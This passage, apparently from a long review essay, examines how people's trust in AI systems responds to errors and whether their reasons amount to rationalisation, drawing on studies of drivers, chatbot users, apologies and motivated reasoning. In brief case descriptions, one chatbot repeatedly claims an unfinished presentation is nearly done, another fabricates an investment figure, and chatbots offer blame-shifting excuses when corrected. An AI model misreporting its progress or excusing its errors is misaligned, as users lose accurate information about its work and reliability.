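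Trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 20 drivers in each group and wide variation among them, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 15 percentage points. Still, the result suggests that late errors look worse mainly because researchers measure trust sooner after them. Ebinger and colleagues explain an older disagreement in a similar way. One study used a single questionnaire at the end and found late failures more harmful. Another added up changes in trust over the whole session and found early failures more harmful, perhaps because the session ended too soon to capture the full effect of the late ones.

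### How trust comes back

Ebinger and colleagues could follow the recovery of trust in the group whose car failed early. Trust was already rising ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it recovered fully by the end of the drive. Drivers' behaviour changed along with the trust they reported. They watched the road more when the car failed, then went back to their videos.

Whether drivers' trust should have recovered so completely depends on what counts as a success. At a belief of 0.9, it takes nine successes to make up for one failure. A 15-minute drive supplies quite a few successes if every minute of steady driving counts, but hardly any if the system is only really tested when something unusual happens. The researchers had told drivers nothing about the system's limitations, so drivers had no particular reason to think the cause of the swerves had gone away. However, they were asked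 how much they trusted the car at that moment, when it was driving straight.

Ebinger and colleagues think that trust returns as drivers fit the failure into their understanding of how the system works, but they did not measure that understanding. A driver who counted the minutes of smooth driving would have given the same ratings as one who excused the swerve by blaming faded lane markings. That excuse may be false, since nobody had mentioned lane markings.

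Drawing on participants' comments, Freel and colleagues write that many "rationalized the errors" by pointing to the system's overall accuracy or playing down the consequences. They use the word more loosely than Schwitzgebel and Ellis do. Thirteen right answers out of 14 are evidence of accuracy, and someone who keeps trusting a classifier because of them may be reasoning in line with the formula.

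### Mistakes that only look like mistakes

All these participants either received the correct answer or could see the failure. A much larger dataset shows what happens when an answer only looks wrong. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely the person in each photograph was to be over 21. An AI assistant then said whether the person was more likely to be over or under 21, and participants could revise their answer. They did not find out who was right before the next face appeared.

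Kovach and colleagues looked for rounds in which the AI seemed to have made an obvious mistake, such as contradicting someone who was almost certain and who then barely changed their answer. People appeared to follow the AI slightly less on the next face, but the effect was close to zero once the researchers controlled for other differences between rounds.

This agrees with Jones and colleagues' finding that, without feedback, people resisted an adviser's false answers and then relied on it as much as before. But it isn't strong evidence of stubbornness, because even with full feedback, someone who had already seen 80 answers and thought the AI was right two-thirds of the time should lower that estimate by less than one percentage point after another error. Participants also often took a disagreement as a sign that they themselves were wrong. When they were at least 90% sure that someone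 was over 21 and the AI said under 21, their average confidence fell from 98% to 78%.

At the start, the researchers told about half of the participants that the AI was right roughly 76% of the time. At the end, these participants estimated its accuracy at 68% on average, and the others estimated 67%. People can evidently hear a system's record and still not adopt it as their estimate, even when the record is better than they thought.

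### Why someone might carry on

Slow learning can keep people relying on a system for longer than they should, even when they make no excuses for it and have no pride to protect. One invented case should have lowered the legal researcher's confidence from 0.9 to 0.818, below the 0.85 she needed to skip checking a citation. If she moves only half as far, like the average participant in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, her confidence falls to 0.859 and she keeps skipping the check until a second failure.

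Bids fell as failures accumulated, trust in the car dropped by about a third, and beliefs moved in the right direction on average, so the experiments rule out indifference to known errors as a general explanation for why people keep trusting AI systems. Reports were also, if anything, slightly more likely to change after a failure than after an equally surprising success, which gives no support to the idea that people generally discount bad news about AI systems. These averages could still hide a minority who excuse every failure, and that minority could include some of the participants who never moved the slider.

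Several ordinary explanations remain. A user may have a strong prior, learn slowly, or regain trust because the system has worked well since. She may also think less of the system but keep using it because her opinion has only a modest effect on what she does. Rationalisation is also possible, but these experiments gave people little reason for it. The drivers had not bought the car, and nobody who bid on the diagram tool had persuaded an employer to pay for it. If the proud researcher had taken part, her slider might have stayed at 90 after an invented case. Her colleague's might have stayed there too, because he remembers a hundred checked answers and his belief has dropped by less than a point.

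## What reasons do people give for carrying on, and do those reasons explain their trust?

Asking the proud researcher and her colleague why they still trust the assistant may not be enough to tell them apart, because a user can sincerely give a reason that has little to do with why she still trusts the system. When researchers ask users about errors, they often say that the system had too little information, that everyone makes mistakes, that the benefits are worth it, or that they never trusted it anyway. Any of these may be true, whether or not it explains the user's trust.

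### Excuses for a wrong personality profile

Wang, Anyi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating AI Fallibility*, told students that an AI agent called SAMI would infer their personalities from a short self-introduction and match them with teammates. In fact, the researchers wrote the profiles themselves, using a personality test each student had taken at least a week earlier. They interviewed 20 students, half of whom had received an accurate profile and half a profile that contradicted their own test answers. Every student also saw SAMI's profiles of two other people, one accurate and one inaccurate.

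The students saw SAMI as a machine, a human or a kind of magic, and sometimes switched between these views within seconds. Wang and colleagues link each view to a way of reacting to mistakes.

| Picture of SAMI | Reaction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Rationalising | A meticulous student whose profile called him careless noted that he had not mentioned the subject in his self-introduction. |
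| Human | Forgiving | A student compared SAMI to a small child who is trying to help. |
| Magic | Over-trusting | A student rated her profile very inaccurate, but still worried that it showed how other people saw her. |

Wang and colleagues use "rationalising" to mean finding excuses for SAMI's errors. The students did make excuses, but trust is rationalised only if a distorting factor is present, and there was no obvious one here, since the students had not chosen SAMI or recommended it to anyone. The interviewers also asked how they thought SAMI worked out its profiles, so even a student with no wish to defend it would probably have offered some explanation.

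The meticulous student's excuse was only partly reasonable. If he wrote nothing about his habits, SAMI could not tell that he was meticulous. But a reliable system with no evidence either way would have omitted the subject instead of calling him careless. His excuse was also false, because the researchers had reversed his test answers, though he could not have known that. The student who compared SAMI to a child had better grounds for her attitude, because SAMI had described her accurately and she was forgiving a mistake about somebody else.

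Only two of the ten students with a false profile gave it the lowest rating for accuracy. The others found some truth in it. Vague descriptions of personality often strike people as true of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. These students were doubting that the profile was wrong more than they were excusing an error. Their doubt may be reasonable, since people's answers to a personality test don't settle what they are like.

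Wang and colleagues then ran a survey experiment with 198 students, without interviews. They measured trust after students had seen the two sample profiles and again after they saw their own. The change in trust was 1.14 points worse for students with a false profile than for those with an accurate one, and students who knew more about AI reacted more strongly. Excuses evidently did not keep most people's trust intact. The survey could not show whether students who made excuses kept more trust than those who made none, so the excuses may not explain why any of them kept trusting the system.

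### "I never had it in the first place"

Other users admit the error and say the system is worth it anyway. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, most of whom used a chatbot every day. Participants recorded examples of their AI use on video, and researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work. Many said AI had increased their agency, meaning their ability to shape their own lives and the world around them. They often treated this as more important than the errors.

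A business owner, called Rhonda in the study, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the presentation was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the slides herself. She kept using the chatbot. She believed it had also helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult, and she considered one failure minor by comparison.

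Sal, a medical student, asked a chatbot for investment advice and found out only after a long exchange that it had made up a key figure. The experience did not make him more cautious. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he explained.

If Sal is right about himself, he has no trust to rationalise and simply relies on a system he thinks poorly of. But his remark fits his behaviour badly. Someone who expects invented figures would normally check the important ones early, and Sal went on for some time before he noticed this one. He was also angry enough to ask the chatbot how it would avoid letting him down again, though people can get angry at a machine without having trusted it, so this doesn't prove that he had. "I never trusted it" is a convenient thing to say after being fooled, because it suggests that one knew better all along. How he treated the chatbot's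 figures before the error would be better evidence than what he said afterwards.

Rhonda's reasoning can be sound. Suppose a chatbot saves its user 20 minutes when it is right and loses her 100 minutes when it is wrong and she doesn't notice. If it is right 90% of the time, she gains 8 minutes per task on average, so she should keep using it despite the errors. But if a five-minute check would catch every error before it did any harm, she would gain 13 minutes per task by checking. The benefits are therefore a good reason to keep using the chatbot, but not to skip the check. As Hieronymi's argument implies, they are also not evidence that its next answer is right.

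Benefits in one part of life also cannot make up for failures in another if the user can keep one use and drop the other. Rhonda could keep asking the chatbot for personal advice and make her own slides. If she trusted it with the next presentation because it had helped her leave a cult, she would be using that benefit as an excuse.

Teddy, a salesman in the same study, thought the risk was worth taking because errors were unlikely and would do little harm. When ChatGPT got stuck on a task, he switched to DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, which solved it. His behaviour changed when the benefits did, as we would expect if he was weighing benefits against risks.

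The benefits can be hard to verify. Rhonda felt that AI had taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80%, which nobody can check, and Beacock and colleagues accept that some perceived gains may be illusory. A user who wants to think well of her choice to use a system can exaggerate its benefits as easily as she can excuse its mistakes. She might therefore judge its accuracy fairly and still be rationalising her reliance on it.

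Self-doubt can also distort a user's judgement. Lila, another participant, kept redrafting work emails with ChatGPT and then blamed herself, rather than the chatbot, for the wasted time. She said she had doubted herself all her life and tended to believe that whatever ChatGPT wrote was better than anything she could write. Like pride, lifelong self-doubt is not evidence of a chatbot's quality.

Errors rarely changed how people in the study used AI, partly because the researchers recruited daily users, which excluded anyone who had given up chatbots after a bad mistake. Google, which makes a chatbot, funded the study and employs several of the researchers. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence can show how people explain their behaviour, but cannot establish with certainty what caused that behaviour.

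### When trust stays the same

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, 187 of whom used language models. Of these users, 49% said hallucinations had not affected their trust, 20% reported a slight loss of trust, and 31% reported a significant loss.

The 49% whose trust had not changed did not necessarily forgive the system. Only 68% of users said they had ever come across a hallucination, while the rest said they had not or were unsure. So as many as 60 of the roughly 92 people in this group may not have known of any error. Others may have had little trust to lose, like the respondent who had been very sceptical from the beginning.

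Some of the 31% had not reacted to an error they had encountered themselves either. They seem to have lost trust during the survey, when the researchers showed them an example of a hallucination. One of them had trusted ChatGPT until then because nothing had tested that trust. This person had used it to summarise a lot of texts and now wondered whether to stop using it altogether.

Respondents who still trusted the system gave reasons of very different quality. One put their trust at 90 to 95% because the answers were usually very good. The system's record is the right kind of reason, but only answers that the respondent had checked should count towards it. Another remarked that ChatGPT can make mistakes like a human. That is true, but people differ a great deal in how often they are wrong, so we can't infer ChatGPT's error rate from the comparison.

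A third respondent would trust the information 100% if a mistake didn't matter, but only 70 to 80% if it had to be correct. This is close to the threshold rule if the percentages describe when to rely on an answer without checking it. They make no sense as estimates of accuracy, because an answer doesn't become more likely to be right when less depends on it. Interviewers who don't separate a user's estimate of the system's accuracy from their willingness to rely on it could easily mistake this sensible policy for an inconsistency.

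Other inconsistencies were real. Some respondents said that they always verified what language models told them, but also that they relied uncritically on those models' summaries. If people are wrong about whether they check, their explanations for not checking are probably unreliable too.

### Excuses that the system supplies

Chatbots often provide an excuse when somebody corrects them, so users need not think of one themselves. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people short exchanges in which a user called Alice catches a chatbot's mistake. The chatbot gives the wrong time for a reservation, suggests careers based on her gender, or cites an article that doesn't exist. Participants repeatedly chose between two apologies. Some apologies were just "I'm sorry", some dwelt on the harm to Alice, and some explained the error.

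Participants preferred explanations overall, but had no clear favourite for the invented article. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people are unsure how to hold a chatbot responsible for such a strange mistake. The content of the explanations may also have mattered. The chatbot blamed the wrong reservation time on a difference in time zones, which would affect only some bookings. This is an excuse, because it gives no reason to doubt the chatbot's general reliability. The chatbot blamed the invented article on producing answers from patterns in its training data without checking them, which would affect everything it says. This is closer to a confession, and a reader who believed it should have trusted the chatbot less.

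Participants also made their own excuses for the chatbot, more often when the excuses were plausible. About 12% of comments on the wrong reservation time blamed the user, for example for giving unclear input, compared with 4% of comments on the invented article. Participants were also more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong time than after the invented article. This is roughly what one would expect if people's excuses followed the evidence, and none of the participants had a stake in Alice's chatbot. Of those who rejected an explanatory apology, about 12% complained that it made excuses or shifted the blame.

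Liking an apology is different from relying on the system again. *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a page by the consultancy OwnYourAI, summarises two experiments published in *AI & Society* that measured how far people followed advice before and after an error. An AI or a human expert helped participants estimate weights or score attractiveness. The adviser gave several accurate estimates, made a large error, and then either apologised in one of several ways or did nothing. The researchers measured reliance as the weight participants gave to the advice, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely).

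Even with an apology, reliance fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human. A simple apology from the AI did not significantly restore reliance. On the weight task, people returned to the AI more readily when its explanation attributed the error to the information it had received, which included no similar images, than when it attributed the error to its own limitations. But explaining the error did not significantly change how confident people said they were in the AI's advice.

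These experiments can show that an excuse changes behaviour, which interviews cannot, because the researchers decided which apology people received. They don't show that anyone rationalised, because both explanations told participants that the AI had trouble with a certain kind of image, and someone who believed this could reasonably rely on it again for other images. OwnYourAI suggests that people see an AI's competence as fixed. If so, a fault in the tool would seem more likely to recur than a gap in its information.

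Other studies disagree about which excuses work best:

- In Kim and Song's *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust* (2021), 193 people played an investment game with an AI adviser. A human-like adviser restored more trust by blaming itself, and a machine-like one by blaming something else.
- Mahmood, Fung and colleagues (2022), in *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, found that people thought better of AI agents that sincerely accepted the blame than of agents that shifted it to others, though with only 37 participants.

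If an apology restores trust equally well whether users believe its explanation or think it is wrong, it must do so by some means other than giving them evidence about the system.

In a further experiment described by TU Dortmund, 261 people saw a conversational agent fail and then try to regain their trust. Human-like responses and technical explanations restored reported trust about equally, but more people continued to use the agent after the technical explanations. As in the weight task, the explanations affected what people did more than the attitudes they reported.

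### Doubting an answer and depending on the system

Liu, Jiang and Pang (2026), in *GAI hallucinations and user dependence*, showed 546 people, most of them Chinese, the same chatbot dialogue about the approval of a quantum-encryption standard. Half read that experts had verified the answer, and half that it contained false or fabricated information. Participants then rated themselves on several 7-point scales. One measured cognitive dissonance, the tension people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their behaviour. One item on this scale was whether they had wondered if they really needed to rely on the model's response. Another scale measured dependence, meaning that people used AI to escape their problems, struggled to cut down, felt uncomfortable without it, or found that it interfered with their work or studies.

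| Average score (1–7) | "Verified" label | "Fabricated" label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5.50 | 4.43 |
| Dissonance | 2.92 | 5.14 |
| Dependence | 3.25 | 2.94 |

People who saw the fabrication label therefore trusted the AI less and depended on it slightly less. Liu and colleagues divided the difference in dependence into several paths, one of which ran through dissonance. People who saw the fabrication label scored 2.227 points higher on dissonance. Among people with the same label and the same levels of trust, frustration and perceived control over the AI's responses, each extra point of dissonance went with 0.196 points more dependence. Multiplying 2.227 by 0.196 gives an indirect path of +0.436. The paths through trust (−0.568), control (−0.184) and frustration (−0.363) were negative, and the remaining +0.360 was not explained by any of the four paths. These five figures add up to −0.319,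 the overall difference in dependence.

The positive link between dissonance and dependence is a correlation, because the researchers controlled only the label, not how much dissonance each person felt. People may have felt torn about relying on a system that had just failed, told themselves that the failure was a fluke, and then relied on the system more. But the influence could also run the other way, since someone who already struggles to cut down has good reason to wonder whether they rely on AI too much. A brief look at one dialogue is also unlikely to have given anyone a habit of using AI to escape their problems.

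Across all participants, people with more dissonance reported less dependence (r = −0.33). The link became positive only when Liu and colleagues adjusted for the label and the other three responses.

Both results could arise without anyone making an excuse. Some people may have doubts about relying on AI because they think it is unreliable, and so depend on it very little. Others may have doubts because they can't stop using it. If the first group is larger, people with more doubts will depend on AI less overall. But among people who trust AI equally, differences in trust can't affect the comparison, so people with more doubts will depend on AI more because they include those who can't stop using it.

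The dissonance questions also measured whether people had doubts, not how they dealt with them. According to dissonance theory, whose experimental support is disputed, a successful excuse should relieve the tension, so someone who had convinced herself that the fabricated answer was a fluke should report little dissonance. People who report both strong doubts and strong dependence look more like the student stuck at 2 AM than like the proud researcher. Liu and colleagues say their data can't support causal conclusions about this path.

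### Sincere reasons that people made up

A user can't tell an interviewer about an influence she doesn't know about. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the far-right pair over the far-left pair by almost four to one. None of them mentioned the stockings' position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked whether the position could have mattered, nearly all said no.

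Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements, so they explain a judgement by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would. Their explanation is correct if the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

The stockings are an imperfect example. A shopper who looked at them from left to right, and switched to the next pair whenever it seemed no worse, could truthfully say that she chose by quality, even if she didn't realise that the order affected the result. The legal researcher could be in the same position. She may be right that her assistant's record matters to her, but not realise that pride determined which part of the record she looked at.

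In other experiments, people gave reasons that could not have been the real ones. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In some rounds, the researchers used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants missed about three quarters of these swaps, which the researchers called "choice blindness". When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had never made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Their explanations were about as specific and confident as those for real choices.

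Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) found the same effect with moral opinions, which are closer to an attitude such as trust. They secretly reversed two statements on a questionnaire that 160 people had just filled in, then asked the participants to discuss their answers. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for it.

A user who has to explain her trust in an AI system may likewise look for a reason that would make it sensible. A good record is probably the first reason she thinks of, whether or not it is why she still trusts the system. So the proud researcher and her colleague might both sincerely say that the assistant is usually right. An interviewer learns less from a more respectable reason, because people would give it even if it didn't explain their trust.

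An invented reason does not prove that someone is rationalising. Participants who praised the wrong photograph had little to gain from defending it. They were confabulating, or giving a false account without intending to deceive. A user who has forgotten the good evidence behind her trust might do the same. Choosing between two strangers' faces also takes only seconds, and people may well understand better why they trust a tool they have used for months.

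### What people's own accounts can establish

People can report what they noticed better than what caused their trust. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants afterwards rated how often their adviser had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.0 for the AI adviser that had been right half the time before the final conversation and 2.4 for the one that had always been right. Participants also rated the less accurate adviser as less reliable (4.0 against 5.4). These ratings can't explain why some participants still followed its advice, but they make it unlikely that participants in general had missed the errors.

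Interviews can also show which excuse a person accepts, and others can often check that excuse. If the legal researcher blames her prompt, a colleague can read it in the log and see whether it was ambiguous. Researchers also need to know which justification to take away in Test A and in experiments that withdraw an excuse, and they can learn this from her answer.

Other people's observations can also help. Beacock and colleagues interviewed some participants together with a friend or relative, partly to see where their accounts differed. A husband who has watched his wife paste citations into memos without looking them up knows that she skipped the check, which she may not admit to herself. He doesn't know her motives any better than she does, but he may have less reason to describe her habits kindly.

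The students in Wang and colleagues' study rated SAMI before the interviewers asked about their reactions, so some may have thought of their explanations only after deciding how much to trust it. If someone records a reason before an error, they can't have invented it afterwards to excuse that error. If Sal had written down, before asking about investments, that he expected the chatbot to invent figures and planned to check them, his remark that he had never trusted it would be much easier to believe.

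## Why can't reactions to errors alone show that someone is rationalising?

Someone whose opinion of an AI system barely changes after an error may be learning slowly, remembering a long record, or defending their decision to buy the system. Even if we knew what they believed before and after the error, and how much the error should have counted, we might not be able to tell whether they were rationalising. A wishful person can react to every error exactly as an unbiased person would, so their reactions may not reveal the bias.

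### Two people with the same reaction

In the earlier example, a reliable assistant gets 5% of its answers wrong and an unreliable one gets 30% wrong, so each error divides the odds that the assistant is reliable by six. The colleague, who has a long record to go on, starts with an 80% chance that the assistant is reliable, or odds of 4 to 1. After one error, his odds are 4 to 6, a 40% chance.

The proud researcher has checked fewer answers, and her evidence supports only a 50% chance that the assistant is reliable. But she wants it to be reliable, and her wish multiplies the odds by four, so she also starts at 80%. After the error, her evidence supports odds of only 1 to 6, or about 14%. Her wish raises those odds to 4 to 6, so she also ends at 40%.

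| Evidence so far | What both of them believe | What her evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| No errors yet | 80% | 50% |
| One error | 40% | 14% |
| Two errors | 10% | 3% |
| One error, then ten right answers | 93% | 78% |

The two will agree however long the table gets, because evidence and wishes both multiply the odds and the order doesn't matter. Her wish therefore has the same effect as a more favourable starting belief.

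The size of her reaction doesn't show that she is rationalising either. She drops by 40 percentage points, slightly more than the 36 she would have dropped without the wish. She also makes the right decision after the error. Her belief that the next answer will be right falls from 0.90 to 0.80, below the earlier checking threshold of 0.85, so she starts checking. Her mistake was not checking from the start, when her evidence supported only 0.825.

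The political scientist Andrew Little (2021) proved the general result in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*. In his model, anyone with a directional motive, meaning a wish to reach a particular conclusion, has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent" who holds identical beliefs after any signal. Comparing how people with different starting beliefs respond to information therefore can't reveal who is motivated, even if researchers follow them over time or ask about several beliefs at once. Finding a Bayesian account of someone's reactions is also no evidence that she was unmotivated, because in this model such an account always exists.

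### What the model assumes

Little (2022), in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*, explains where the multiplication comes from. Each person has an objective belief, which is what her evidence supports, and likes some possible states of the world more than others. She enjoys giving a high probability to the states she likes, but pays a penalty for moving away from the objective belief. (The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.) The best compromise gives each state a probability proportional to

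objective probability × eᵛ

where v is how much she likes believing in that state. With only two states, the wish multiplies the odds by e raised to the difference between the two values of v. A difference of about 1.4 gives the researcher's factor of four.

The equivalence depends on strong assumptions. She has to process the evidence correctly, apart from the wish's effect. How much she likes each state has to stay the same whatever she learns, and the wish has to affect her overall belief only once.

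Each error the assistant makes divides the odds by six, so a wish that multiplies them by four just once offsets less than one error. To stay confident through a long run of errors, the researcher would need a far stronger wish, or one that raises the odds again after each error.

Suppose her wish does multiply the odds by four after every error. Each error then divides her odds by only 1.5, so she goes from 80% to 73% after one error and 64% after two. No starting belief can produce both drops in someone who accepts the 5% and 30% error rates. Researchers who knew she accepted those rates could therefore detect the bias.

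But they would have to know how she interpreted the errors. If she thought her prompts were so vague that even a reliable assistant would fail on 20% of them, and an unreliable one on 30%, an unbiased update would also divide her odds by 1.5. Little and Nunnari (2025) point out in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that judging an update requires knowing how likely the news was under each possibility, as well as the person's beliefs before and after. Those likelihoods are rarely available for real news.

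### Honest doubts about the evidence

Whether someone believes a report of an error can depend on who made it. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, discuss a person who rejects a scientific report on climate change and accepts an article calling it a hoax. He would reach the same belief whether he was defending a conclusion he liked or wanted the truth but distrusted scientists and trusted the outlet that published the article.

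Druckman and McGrath consider two explanations for an experiment in which a message about the scientific consensus persuaded most groups but not well-informed Republicans. Those Republicans may have dismissed the message because they disliked it, or because they already had little faith in climate scientists. Druckman and McGrath conclude that most of the evidence for motivated reasoning fits both explanations, not that motivated reasoning is rare. To establish it, researchers would need to show that someone had a directional goal and processed the information to serve it.

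The distinction matters to anyone trying to change a person's mind. Someone with honest doubts about a source should change her mind when given one that meets her standards, but someone defending a conclusion would do so only if her motive changed or she found another way to satisfy it.

A user can have good reason to disbelieve a report that her AI system made a mistake. Suppose the researcher thinks the assistant is right 90% of the time, and a critic who judges citations correctly 80% of the time tells her that one is false. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that the citation is false is

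(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31.

She should conclude that the critic is probably wrong. *Reasoning about climate change* similarly notes that when scientific evidence contradicts what someone already believes, it can be rational to suspect the source. Doubting the critic can therefore be honest, but she should still look up the citation, because the warning has lowered her confidence in it to 69%.

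Excuses are just as hard to interpret. Little, in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, proposes that people want only certain core beliefs to be true, but distort other beliefs to fit them. The researcher cares whether the assistant is reliable, not whether her prompt was ambiguous, but an ambiguous prompt would help to explain the error.

Suppose that 20% of her prompts are ambiguous and that either kind of assistant fails on half of those. On clear prompts, the error rates are 5% and 30% as before. After an error, her evidence supports a 42% chance that the prompt was ambiguous. Her wish about the assistant raises her estimate to 56%, though she has no wish about the prompt. But the colleague, who honestly started at 80%, would also reach 56%, so he accepts the excuse as readily as she does. Both then think there is a 62% chance that the assistant is reliable.

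### The need for a benchmark

In statistics, bias means a systematic departure from the right value. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Adam Harris drew on this definition in *What Does It Mean to be Biased* (2014) and compared claims about motivated reasoning with standards for how people should reason. Without such a standard, we can see that two people disagree but not which of them, if either, is biased.

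In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) compared people's political beliefs after new information with those of an unbiased Bayesian. They report that more analytic thinkers came closer to this benchmark, which counts against the idea that clever people are especially good at bending evidence to fit their politics. But a benchmark calculated from someone's stated starting belief can't show whether wishful thinking had already raised that belief. The forecasts that Biswas and colleagues collected before any errors have the same limitation.

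Researchers can also use other people's judgements as a benchmark. *Of preferences and priors* reports four studies, with 4,010 participants in total, in which some people rated the quality of politically relevant research before learning which side its results favoured. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who knew the results. A difference between the groups doesn't prove motivated reasoning, because a surprising result can be a fair reason to suspect a study, as with the study whose results favoured ice cream. The researchers therefore modelled people's preferences separately from their prior beliefs.

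### News that should change nothing

A more radical solution is to give people news from which an unbiased person would learn nothing. Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, did this with factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans would probably like different answers. One gave the American murder rate in 2008, just before Barack Obama became president, as 54 per million, and asked for the rate in 2016. (It was 53.)

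Participants first gave their median estimate, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then read a message saying that the answer was greater or less than their estimate. The message came from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants weren't told which, and had to say how likely it was that the source was True News.

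Suppose someone's estimate is 60 and she reads that the answer is greater. True News would send that message if the answer were above 60, and Fake News would send it if the answer were below 60. She thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below 60, so the message gives her no information about its source. If she thought the two sources were equally likely before reading it, she should still think so. The same is true if she reads that the answer is less than 60.

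By using each person's own median, Thaler removed the effect of differing beliefs about the answer. A Republican who thinks crime soared and a Democrat who thinks it fell give different estimates, but neither should learn anything about the source. In his model, a person's judgement of the source has three parts:

log-odds after the message = log-odds before + log(likelihood ratio) + φ × (pull of the motive)

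The likelihood ratio compares how likely each source was to send the message. Here it is 1, so its logarithm is zero. Someone who learns at half speed halves this logarithm, which leaves it at zero, so slow learning can't make them respond differently to welcome and unwelcome messages. In the final term, φ is the person's susceptibility to motivated reasoning, which is zero for a Bayesian.

Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018. Of the 1,300 Americans who finished it, 987 passed attention and comprehension checks, and 897 of these preferred one party to the other. Accurate answers improved their chance of a $10 bonus. Across nine political topics, they thought messages that suited their party were 9.1 percentage points more likely to be True News than messages that didn't (standard error 0.6). The difference was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics and larger among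 stronger partisans. On neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, their trust was in between. A replication a year later confirmed the main results.

On average, participants gave welcome messages roughly a 62% chance of being true and unwelcome ones 53%, so their odds for welcome messages were about one and a half times as high. That is much weaker than the researcher's factor of four, though a small effect could matter if it occurred with every piece of news.

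Participants also put more trust in messages that they had outscored other people in the experiment, so the effect extends from politics to self-image. On the political topics, they trusted false messages about 6 points more than true ones. A false message always told them that the truth lay further in the direction of their existing error, and Thaler suggests that earlier motivated reasoning had helped cause that error.

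### What Thaler's design has to assume

The calculation works only if people's stated medians are accurate. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 54.5% chance that the answer lies on her party's side of the median she stated. Even without motivated reasoning, she should think a welcome message 54.5% likely to be true and an unwelcome one 45.5% likely. A 9-point gap, as large as the one Thaler found, could therefore come from fairly small errors in the medians, provided most people erred away from their party's side.

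Thaler acknowledges that this kind of misreporting could explain the results. People might give a hasty first estimate, then move towards their party's answer when the second screen makes them think again. He found no sign that people thought harder about welcome news, since they spent about 15 seconds on both welcome and unwelcome messages. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because thinking more about any message might move people towards their party's answer.

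He has better answers to some other objections:

- **Random errors in the medians** would not favour one party's messages over the other's. Confusing the median with the mean would matter only if people's beliefs were skewed, and the results were similar for estimates that fell exactly halfway between a participant's upper and lower bounds.
- **Deliberately giving a bad estimate** could earn extra points on the question about the source. But participants didn't know about that question in the first round, and their estimates were no better then than in later rounds.
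- **Misunderstanding Fake News** as a source of random messages would change nothing, because a welcome message would still be no more likely to come from one source than the other.

A test can also detect motivated reasoning only if researchers correctly guess what people want to believe. If they guess wrong, or people have no preferred answer, someone prone to motivated reasoning will look like a Bayesian. A null result on one question therefore doesn't show that a person is unbiased on another. Thaler's companion paper, *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020), includes this possibility in the same model.

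The design also can't detect the kind of wish in Little's model. If a wish has already shaped someone's median and has no further effect, she considers both messages equally likely and learns nothing from either, just as a Bayesian would. Thaler can tell motivated reasoners from Bayesians because he tests for a motive that acts again when news arrives. The proud researcher could pass such a test about her assistant's accuracy if her pride had affected her beliefs only before she gave her estimate.

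The experiment also doesn't identify individual rationalisers, because the 9 points are an average over thousands of judgements and each person made only a few. Participants chose a number on a scale without giving a reason, so the results show motivated reasoning in the broad sense, but we don't know whether anyone produced a justification.

### Counting the same news twice

A second way to look for a motive is to ask people whether two pieces of news should count as one. Someone who wanted to think well of a system could treat its errors as a single mistake but count each success separately.

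*Motivated Mislearning* (Bolte and Fan, 2022) tested this with messages about people's own intelligence. Participants took a short IQ test and estimated their chance of having scored in the top half. The computer then generated two independent reports on whether they had, each with a two-thirds chance of being right. One simulated player, Ann, passed on the first report, and another, Bob, was equally likely to pass on the first or the second. Participants saw both messages and judged whether Bob's came from the second report.

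Two matching messages suggest that Bob has repeated Ann's report. The messages always match if he repeats it, but if he passes on the other report, they match five times in nine for someone who thinks she had an even chance of being in the top half. When she sees a match, she should think there is a 36% chance that Bob's message is new. The correct figure depends on her starting belief, but lies between 25% and 40%.

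Most people overestimated the probability that Bob's message was new, which is a common mistake even without a motive. But among the 444 participants who saw two matching messages about their own score, those who got good news put this probability about 4 percentage points higher than those who got bad news. This comparison adjusts for the correct answer and for whether people had actually scored in the top or bottom half. The second adjustment is necessary because high scorers got good news more often and may also have been better at the puzzle.

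Another 454 participants saw matching messages about a ball drawn at random, with odds chosen to match their estimates of their own test results. They had no reason to prefer either outcome, and the researchers found no significant difference in how they responded to the two kinds of message. This comparison is important because adjusting for the Bayesian figures may not remove every difference in how people approached the puzzle. Participants' answers barely followed those figures even when they had no stake.

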